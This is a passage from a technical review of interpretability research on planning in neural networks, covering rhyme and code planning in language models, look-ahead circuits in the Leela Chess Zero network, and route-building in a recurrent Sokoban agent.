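One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote its first line of code, which began with "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a loop that looked for the largest single digit, and the program failed. This is good evidence that the feature influenced the code before the word "sort" appeared.

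A less convincing example is a task to compute tetrahedral numbers, which the model solved with a formula containing "(n + 2)". Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But Gemma's activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the activations at "find" can't contain information about tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing the feature must have changed the code for some other reason. A feature can therefore meet both criteria without representing a plan for the task.

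The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The researchers found planning features in it too, and suggest that instruction tuning improves the choice of target rather than creating the ability to plan.

### Why the results for small models seem to conflict

The findings of Maar and Nainani can both be correct. Suppose a small model attends to "wing" as it writes and gradually becomes more likely to produce phrases that could end in "sing" or "ring". Steering at "wing" would change the phrases and the rhyme, so the model would pass Maar's tests, but it would fail Nainani's if no earlier feature represented the specific word that ended the line. Representing a rhyming sound is also an easier requirement than representing one exact word.

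The studies also differ in how much evidence they have. Maar and colleagues sampled 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family or steering pair, which lets them detect a tendency that appears in only some lines. Nainani's detailed result for poetry covers one completion of one prompt.

Prompts can also affect whether a model rhymes at all. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), the base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed after a single line of verse, but rhymed 78% of the time after a rhyming couplet had set the pattern. Similarly, Maar's question prompts included examples with "a bicycle" and "an airplane", and the researchers kept questions that at least two of three smaller models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen instead tested whether models chose the right article without steering, and the smallest models failed.

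### One target or several candidates

Most of these experiments test whether a model has a target, without establishing how many candidates it holds. A vector for "-ight" could represent only the sound that "light", "night" and "bright" share, so it doesn't satisfy the separation test.

Maar and colleagues came closer to that test by steering between "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the newline changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Both words rhyme with "tight", so a general preference for the rhyme can't explain these changes. The models can therefore respond to information about a particular word at the newline, but the experiment doesn't show that both words were active there before the steering.

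Nainani's pipeline searches only for tokens that appear in the model's actual output, so it would miss a candidate the model considered and rejected. The researchers describe one case of competing plans, in which the base model had features for both "2" and "-" while attempting the tetrahedral task. But its incorrect formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), contains both tokens, so the features could have been two parts of the same plan. Still, suppressing "-" led to the correct formula, much as suppressing "rabbit" led Haiku to "habit".

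Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, searched more directly for candidate rhymes in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Features for upcoming rhymes were no more common at the newline than in the middle of a line. Adding a feature for a rhyming word at the newline made the model start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end. A plan might be represented by other features, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines ended with the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. If these small models hold several candidate rhymes, they do not appear to store them at the newline.

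## Looking ahead along one line of play in a chess network

A chess puzzle has a known best continuation, so researchers can decide in advance which future move to look for inside a network. Verse has no single best continuation, since many different second lines would work. Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles to study the neural network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine. They found strong evidence that the network uses a move two turns ahead to choose its current move.

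Later work on the same network builds on their study. Cruz (2025) extended the experiments in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated them on other puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

### A network trained on the results of a search

The chess engine Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that explores possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. The network's policy output gives a probability for each legal move, which guides which moves the search explores. Its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position the search reaches. Jenner and colleagues ran the network without the search, once per position, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single forward pass.

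The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Each square of the board is one token, and every square can attend to every other. The logit for a move depends only on the final activations at two squares, the source square that the piece leaves and the target square where it lands. This suggested to the researchers that the network might also store information about future moves on the source and target squares of those moves.

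The policy plays well even without search. A bot using a slightly smaller version of it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

The training method gives some reason to expect look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues explain that, for each position, the policy learns to match the share of visits the search program gave to each move. The version Jenner's team studied learned from searches run with an earlier network. Training therefore rewards the network for matching the result of a search through many positions in a single pass, but it doesn't determine how the network does this.

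The original network takes the current position and several earlier ones from the game as input. The researchers trained it a little further to work from the current position alone, because they wanted to alter positions without inventing a matching history. The new version played as strongly as the original.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the first move belongs to the player solving the puzzle, the second to the opponent and the third to the player again. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

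- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple rules can probably solve. The second removes puzzles that Leela gets wrong, because on those puzzles the network might be following any of many wrong lines, and the researchers would not know which to look for. The third makes the reply predictable, so there is one clear third move to find. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set.

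In one position, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight for nothing.

Activation patching also requires a corrupted version of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept candidates that cut Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since a new, stronger move could then replace the original correct move. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

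In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the king. A pawn there blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works. A rule based only on the knight, the king and the squares around them could easily miss the difference.

### The target square of the third move

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct first move fell. In the knight puzzle, the drop was largest at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer and at g6 in a late layer.

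Two of these results follow from the network's design. The inputs differ only at h6, so any difference must start there, and the network computes the logit for the knight move partly from the final activations at g6. The design does not explain the importance of h4, an empty square that matters only because the rook will move there two turns later. This suggests that, by the middle layers, the activations at h4 contain information about whether the rook move works.

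The same pattern appears in the averages over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, which divides the odds by about 6.6. For a demanding comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the altered square and the first move's target. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to divide the odds by 1.7.

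The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter much, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. They found similar results overall when they measured the network's estimated chance of winning instead of its move probabilities, probably because both outputs draw on the same 15 layers.

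The effect is large on average but inconsistent, and some puzzles don't show it, as Jenner acknowledged in an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. His team inspected some of these puzzles and could explain many of them, but he accepted that readers might not find these explanations convincing.

### One attention weight between two moves

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel from the third move's target square to the first move's. The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

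Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, these squares are h4 and g6. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time" because it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

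Setting this one weight to zero, with the rest of the network intact, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so zeroing one at random would rarely be expected to matter. The head's location in the network also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target square is important in layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square matters most after layer 12.

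However, the drop was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so this route can't account for all of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz also sorted puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When all three land on one square, two heads in layer 11 appeared more important. When they land on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

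Jenner and colleagues had already found that, in puzzles where the first two target squares differ, removing L12H12's attention weight between the first and third targets did less damage than removing its other 4,095 weights. The head therefore seems to be specialised for a common tactical pattern, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

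To use a future move, the network must work out what the move achieves. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention weights resemble the legal moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The attention in a knight head, for example, links squares a knight's move apart. The researchers found weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left them out. The network seems to handle queen moves mostly with the bishop and rook heads, pawns move and capture in different ways, and too few puzzles began with a king move.

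The researchers suspected that these piece-movement heads help analyse the consequences of the third move. To test this, they blocked attention to the move's target square in every head for the type of piece that would land there. They left the link between the target and source squares open so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the knight puzzle, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to the king's square but preserve the link between h4 and d4.

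The knight puzzle only illustrates the method. The researchers restricted this experiment to puzzles whose best line continues after the third move, so that there were later consequences to analyse. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The damage therefore depended on both the type of piece and the square it would move to.

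The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because the intervention is much larger. For a rook, it removes about 1,800 attention weights across 29 heads instead of one. The heads probably also help with simpler tasks, such as detecting which pieces are currently under attack. But in a puzzle like the example, no rook is on h4 yet, so information about what a rook would attack from there concerns a future position.

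### Reading the third move from the activations

To find out what information the third move's target square holds, the researchers trained a probe to identify the third move. They gave it the activations from one layer and the target square of the first move, which anyone can read from Leela's output. The probe then scored every square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t) + c

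Here h(y) and h(t) are the activations at square y and at the first move's target t, while U, V and c are learned from examples. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, t is g6 and the correct answer is h4. This is a bilinear probe, meaning that the score is linear in the activations of each square separately. The researchers modeled its form on how an attention head computes how strongly one square attends to another, because of what they had seen in L12H12.

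They trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on the network with random weights. Picking a square at random would succeed only about 1.6% of the time, less often than the probe did on the random network, so the position alone may give the probe some clues. Sandmann and colleagues later measured 90% accuracy on a set of 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters. A second probe in the original study used the target square to find the source square, such as d4.

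The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles, since each has one clear continuation that Leela plays correctly. The probe also did not lead to a clear causal test. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but that random changes did similar harm. His team had no experiment in which adding a direction made the network prepare for a different third move. The probe identifies the third move, but the evidence that Leela depends on it comes from patching and ablation.

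### Why simple rules cannot explain the results

A simple rule might favour knight checks against a king with few free squares. Applying it would require information about g6, h8 and the squares nearby, but not about h4. The rule would also give the same move after the change at h6, whereas Leela does not. A network built from many such rules could depend on an empty square by accident in one puzzle, but in Leela the important square tends to be the target of the third move across thousands of positions. The filters did not use Leela's activations, so they could not have directly selected puzzles in which this square was important.

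A more complex rule is harder to exclude. The network could have learned that the knight sacrifice works if the king is on h8, the white queen covers g8, a rook can reach h4 and nothing can block the file. This rule would also depend on h4 and h6, so patching either square could disrupt it. If the network represented the rook move and used it to choose the knight move, it would still be looking ahead, but it would need a separate rule for each combination.

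The two explanations predict different results for combinations that never occurred in training. If the training games often included this checkmate but never with a bishop able to block it, a network relying on a memorised rule could miss the defence, while one using a general method could find it by combining what it had learned about bishops and checks. Testing this would require control over the training games. For now, the piece-movement heads suggest that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms in many kinds of position, and the narrow role of L12H12 suggests that other parts are more specialised.

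The order in which the network works is also unclear. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan, and the experiments are compatible with either. The network might first find an attractive checkmate and then choose a move that prepares for it, much as Haiku picks a rhyme and then writes towards it. Or it might evaluate several first moves by what could follow each, which would be closer to beam search.

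The findings are also compatible with a network that examines only one promising line and switches to a safe move if that line fails. Each puzzle has a single best line, so the study did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz later examined puzzles with alternative lines and lines of up to seven moves.

### How puzzle selection affects the results

The filters changed the mix of puzzles as well as their difficulty. The first two moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones. In many of these same-square puzzles, the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that such sacrifices are especially hard for the small network. A sacrifice loses material immediately and brings an advantage only later, so a move chosen by counting pieces would tend not to be a sacrifice.

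The effects are generally much stronger when the two target squares coincide. Most of the puzzles behind an average such as 1.88 are of this kind, so the original mix of puzzles would probably give a lower figure. Except for L12H12, the results for the remaining 17% show the same broad pattern but weaker, so look-ahead does not appear to be limited to sacrifices.

The study can't establish how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, where many positions contain no tactical combination. In his interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place but has less influence when heuristics are enough to find the move. Blocking the look-ahead in such a position wouldn't change the network's choice.

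## Alternative lines of play, and preferences that override them, in the same chess network

Cruz extended the experiments of Jenner and colleagues to longer lines, then looked for positions where the network divides its probability between two lines. Sandmann and colleagues studied another kind of conflict, where look-ahead supports one move but the network plays another.

### Longer lines and the squares they share

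Cruz labels a puzzle by the squares its moves land on, giving each new square the next digit. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, so the label is 112. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares is labeled 123. The prefix M marks a line that leads to checkmate, and N marks one that does not. The knight puzzle leads to checkmate, so its full label is M112.

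For lines of five moves, Cruz reused the about 22,000 puzzles from the original study. Another 2,200 puzzles have lines of seven moves, again counting each player's moves separately. Patching the target square of the fifth move had a strong effect in puzzles with the pattern 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. The third move follows the same order, with the strongest effect in 112 and the weakest in 122. A future move matters most when the opponent has just captured the piece the player last moved, and least when it recaptures on the square where the opponent has just landed.

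L12H12, the attention head that links the third move's target to the first move's, broadly follows this pattern too. In 11223 puzzles, it links the fifth move's target directly to the first move's. The head therefore responds to a relation between moves rather than a fixed distance into the future, which is more general than one rule for each depth. But it runs only once per forward pass, so the network does not repeat it to extend a line. There are also exceptions to the pattern, such as 12334 puzzles, where it predicts a link from the fifth move but the head mainly links the third move to the first.

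Head L12H12 has a larger effect in lines that lead to checkmate, while head L12H17 has a larger effect in lines that don't. L12H17 also matters more than L12H12 in five-move lines that return to their first square, such as 11231. Some parts of Leela's look-ahead therefore work at several depths, but only for certain kinds of tactics.

The seventh move seems close to the limit of how far ahead Leela looks. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Probes could also identify the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect when none of the player's own moves used the same squares. Leela may use this information indirectly, or hardly at all.

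### Positions with two good moves

To study alternatives, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for positions with two clear lines, A and B. Leela had to give the first move of each line a probability of at least 30%, and the reply and third move at least 70% each. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's best line, and Cruz excluded best lines that ended in checkmate. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that an experimenter could patch a move in one line without patching the other. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

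The corrupted boards for these puzzles make both first moves worse but keep them legal. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa, as expected, because a move's logit depends directly on its target square. More interestingly, patching the target square of B's third move often raised the log odds of A's first move, so information about a move two turns ahead in one line affected the choice between the two lines.

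L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant links between the lines. This is better evidence of binding than the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because both candidates have a third move that affects the output.

The sample is small and unusual. Cruz reports patching results for four patterns of squares, with 36 to 111 puzzles each. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela still noticeably preferred one of the first moves. The patching effects varied by pattern and were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. The sample can't show how often Leela follows a second line in ordinary games, because it includes only positions where the network had two strong candidates.

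The separation between lines was less clear when both led to checkmate. Cruz found no puzzle in the database with two first moves that each forced mate in two, so built some positions by hand. In these positions, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. The links might be part of a comparison between the lines, or the head might attend to any square that matters for a checkmate without tracking which line it belongs to. Leela sometimes played neither winning move, and Cruz notes that such positions may never have appeared in its training.

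### Why one line's loss is the other's gain

It is tempting to read the result for the third moves as evidence that Leela compares the lines and rejects the weaker one. The output format alone could produce it, however. Softmax makes the probability of each move depend on the logits of all the others. If there were only two moves, with logits a and b, the probability and log odds of A would be

p(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

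log odds of A = a − b

If A and B are the only legal moves, lowering B's logit b by 1 raises the log odds of A by exactly 1, even if nothing about A has changed. Real positions have more legal moves, which weakens the effect. If A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%, lowering b by 1 raises the log odds of A by 0.73.

Two processes that never exchange information could thus produce Cruz's result. One would assign a logit to A and the other a logit to B, each taking into account the third move of its own line. Damage to B's third move would lower B's logit, and softmax would then raise A's probability. The finding supports the claim that Leela evaluates two lines, but not that it has a procedure for comparing them and pruning the weaker one.

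The system as a whole does compare moves, since the move with the highest logit after the softmax is chosen. The scoring test is therefore partly met, because what happens two moves later in B changes B's score, and the choice follows the scores. But every policy network with a softmax output compares its moves in this sense, including one that consists only of memorised rules. Internal beam search would also have to use the scores to decide which lines to continue.

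The logarithm of p(A)/p(C), where C is a third, unrelated move, would separate the two explanations because it equals a − c and doesn't depend on b. If patching B's third move raised this ratio, the two lines would have to interact before the output. Cruz's log odds combine any such interaction with the effect of softmax.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively show whether Leela evaluates each line by true planning or by sophisticated pattern matching. Leela could have learned one complex rule that favours A and another that favours B, each sensitive to the square of a later move.

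*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) also found that rival moves depend on largely separate computations in BT4, a newer Leela network. The study broke the network's activations down into features and selected the 100 with the most influence on each of the two most probable moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of the combined set. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%. Removing a feature in those positions changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%.

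Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. It satisfies much of the separation test and is consistent with two evaluations that interact only at the output. Averaging could still hide a few strong links between the moves, and comparing moves matters least in positions with a clear favourite.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues looked at how the network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which feeds the activations after a given layer to the output stage as if the remaining layers had contributed nothing. For Leela, they set the outputs of those later layers to zero but kept the rescaling steps between them. This yields a full set of move probabilities for the input and for each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

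These policies then played each other from 200 standard openings. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one. The policy read from the input had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, then slowly to 1,117 after layer 11, and faster to 1,670 after layer 13. The full network reached 2,268, so the last layer added almost 600 points.

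Training never required the middle layers to supply a move directly, so a layer that gives a poor reading may still contain useful information. Researchers sometimes train a small decoder to correct for this. Sandmann and colleagues did not, because the decoder learns to match the final output and would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

### Puzzles solved and then lost

In some puzzles, the right move was the most probable one after an earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using filters like those of the original look-ahead study, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network found the rest of the winning line once given the first move. Four other Leela networks also had forgotten puzzles.

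In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. More than three quarters of the correct first moves give check, and a similar share are captures. In 68.3% of cases, Leela instead chose a quiet move, one that neither gives check nor captures a piece.

Some of these solutions could be accidents, since with so many layers a move may rank first in one of them by chance. But 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the final layer's attention step, and the network's answer became wrong in the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

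Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the target square of the third move had an unusually large effect, as in solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, the effect exceeded 95% of those from random squares.
- Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move to the first lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
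- A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The researchers also tested whether the earlier solutions depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles, the patching effect was present and the right move ranked first after layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights together did so in 9.8%. Removing both the L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in L13H3 displaced it in 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because information about the third move can travel by other routes. Simpler rules may still have found many of the solutions.

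### The value of a position before and after the move

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after Leela's top move. The network therefore appears to evaluate these moves more accurately than its choice suggests, but the researchers obtained the values by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. The comparison uses two extra forward passes and starts one move further into the line.

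In forgotten puzzles, the value output also misses the win at the puzzle position itself, with average estimates of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. For solved puzzles, the average estimated chance of winning is 63.0%. After the right move in a forgotten puzzle, the estimate rises to 75.6%. The 97.0% is thus good evidence that Leela can rate the resulting position as better, but not that it did so in the pass that chose the move.

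When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full chess engine, which adds an external search to the network, it recovered forgotten puzzles if it had enough time, because it could evaluate the position after the sacrifice. It needed more search with the final layer's policy than with layer 13's.

### Steering against safe play

A preference for safety might explain the shift from sacrifices to quiet moves. To measure such preferences, the researchers used scoring terms from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with a handwritten evaluation function. The terms include each side's king safety and threats. The researchers calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change each term on average. The last few layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

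The researchers then computed the direction in the activations that most increased the final policy's preference for a given term, and steered along it or against it. The best result came from steering after layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding those also used to choose the steering strength.

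Random directions had a much smaller effect, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the improvement. But besides recovering lost solutions, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. A network that plays more boldly will do well on tactical puzzles simply because their solutions tend to be bold. Of the forgotten solutions, 98.3% begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

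Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their steering merely favoured those types of move. Terms more closely associated with those moves tended to work better, but the opponent-threats term had a larger effect than this association predicted. So there is fairly strong evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the lost solutions. The researchers have not identified the weights that implement this preference.

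BT4 offers a similar case in a single position. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Deleting a white pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. Removing an early feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to the network putting too much weight on defence.

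### How heuristics can decide against look-ahead

In one forgotten puzzle, Leela gave the right first move, which begins a mate in two, a probability of 5.8%. When the researchers removed the L12H12 weight between the third and first moves, the probability fell to 1.0%. Look-ahead through this one connection had raised the odds of the move about sixfold, but other influences still outweighed it.

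The final output can therefore depend on look-ahead and still be wrong because of a heuristic. Even when a network has a look-ahead mechanism, something else may determine what the network does, so a wrong move doesn't establish that look-ahead failed.

The preference for safety could override a sacrifice in two ways. Leela might follow the sacrifice to its end and undervalue the result, with the heuristic scoring the outcome in a small search. Or a separate rule might add to the logits of quiet moves independently of any line. Steering lowers the influence of safety in both cases, so it doesn't show which is happening.

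The preference also doesn't follow simply from what training rewards. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have pushed the policy towards the solution. They suggest that Leela learned a habit that suits most games and also applies it in rare positions where it is harmful. The large gain in playing strength from the last layer fits this explanation, although that layer does more than favour safe moves.

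### Whether the changing rankings amount to pruning

On 10,000 positions from computer games, the entropy of Leela's intermediate policies, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. A search that prunes would instead gradually settle on fewer candidates. The ranking of the moves had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, so Leela seems to keep reordering its moves until late in the forward pass.

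Reordering alone isn't evidence against beam search, which can rank a candidate higher after extending it. But beam search cannot bring back a candidate it has dropped. The table gives the probabilities of three moves in a puzzle that Leela solves. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and, after a pawn captures it, moving a rook to h6 for checkmate.

| Layer | Knight to g3 | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
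|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 7.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
| 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
| 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% |
| 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Final | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

At layer 4, the winning knight move ranked 15th, so a beam would have needed a width of at least 15 to keep it. Two layers later, it ranked first. This example is evidence against pruning by these probabilities, but the network could hold candidates in activations that the logit lens doesn't decode as moves.

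The lens may also show a future move as if it were the next one. Sandmann and colleagues interpret the rook's lead at layer 12 as a preference for playing it immediately, perhaps to pin a pawn. But rook to h6 is the third move of the winning line, and Leela stores information about third moves on their target squares. The output stage might convert that information into support for playing the rook first.

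Forgotten puzzles look more like pruning, since a strong candidate move loses its place because of how the network values it. Steering after layer 13 often brings the move back, which resembles the test of raising a candidate's score to keep it from dropping out. But beam search prunes to leave fewer lines to extend in the next round, whereas most of these moves lose their lead in the last feed-forward step, when Leela has no layers left to extend any line.

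## Building a plan from both ends in a Sokoban network

Leela's network starts afresh at every position, so it has to compute any line of moves in one pass through its 15 layers. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban can keep a partial plan and continue building it on the next move. Researchers have traced much of this planning to particular weights, including some that weaken bad routes and others that select between competing ones.

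### A puzzle game and a network with memory

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on this game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The agent received a reward for each box it put on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move. Unlike Leela, it did not learn from the results of a search program, and it had no built-in model of the game to plan with. Their best design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), solved 99% of the ordinary test levels after a billion training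 steps, compared with 84% for a design with a built-in way to simulate future moves.

The DRC is a recurrent network, not a transformer. It stores its activations in maps laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Because it is recurrent, it keeps these maps from one move to the next. Each layer updates a square mainly from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

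The version most later studies use has three layers and runs through them three times per move. Each run is called a tick. One move therefore allows nine sequential layers of computation, and five moves allow 45, all with the same three sets of weights.

This may explain why extra time helps. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network kept updating its maps, and its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A recurrent network without board-shaped maps did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. With further training, it grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve those without extra time.

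Memory can also replace layers. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents that ran through their layers only once per move in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. With a similar amount of computation per move, agents that kept their activations between moves did best with two to four layers. Agents that started afresh each move did worse, and under the largest budget they were still improving at 16 layers. A two-layer agent with memory began with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves.

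### Reading a plan from the board

Better play after a pause is only behavioural evidence, since the network could be using the time for something other than planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans in the activations of a DRC agent. They trained probes to predict two things about each square:

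- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later in the level, so they are not visible on the board.

The simplest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. Bush and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. For box pushes in the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 across the four directions. Probes that read a 3 × 3 patch scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the network's activations but only 0.40 to 0.42 on the board itself. Most of the information therefore comes from the network's computation.

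The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues followed these routes from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the network replaced it with a longer route that worked. In other levels, the network first routed two boxes to the same target and then rerouted one of them.

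These examples come from levels that the researchers built to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. But the process also occurred in levels unlike any in training. The network connected boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the agent was missing from the board. If a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another. But when the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network sometimes ignored the new route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

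### Extra time and edited plans

A corridor experiment links the growth of a route to the benefit of extra time. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push that box aside instead, which it can discover only by working back from the far end.

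With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra steps. To do the same, it needed two extra steps for a corridor of 10 squares and three for one of 14. In examples with the longest corridor, the arrows extended backward from the far end during the pause, and the plan for the first box changed once the arrows reached the entrance. A fixed rule about the entrance would not explain why longer corridors take more time.

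To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the shorter route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with directions from untrained probes.

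| Layer edited | Long path for agent | Same, untrained probe | Long route for box | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results are good evidence that the agent follows the plans the probes detect. They don't show that the network had compared the two routes, because the edits marked one of them as closed.

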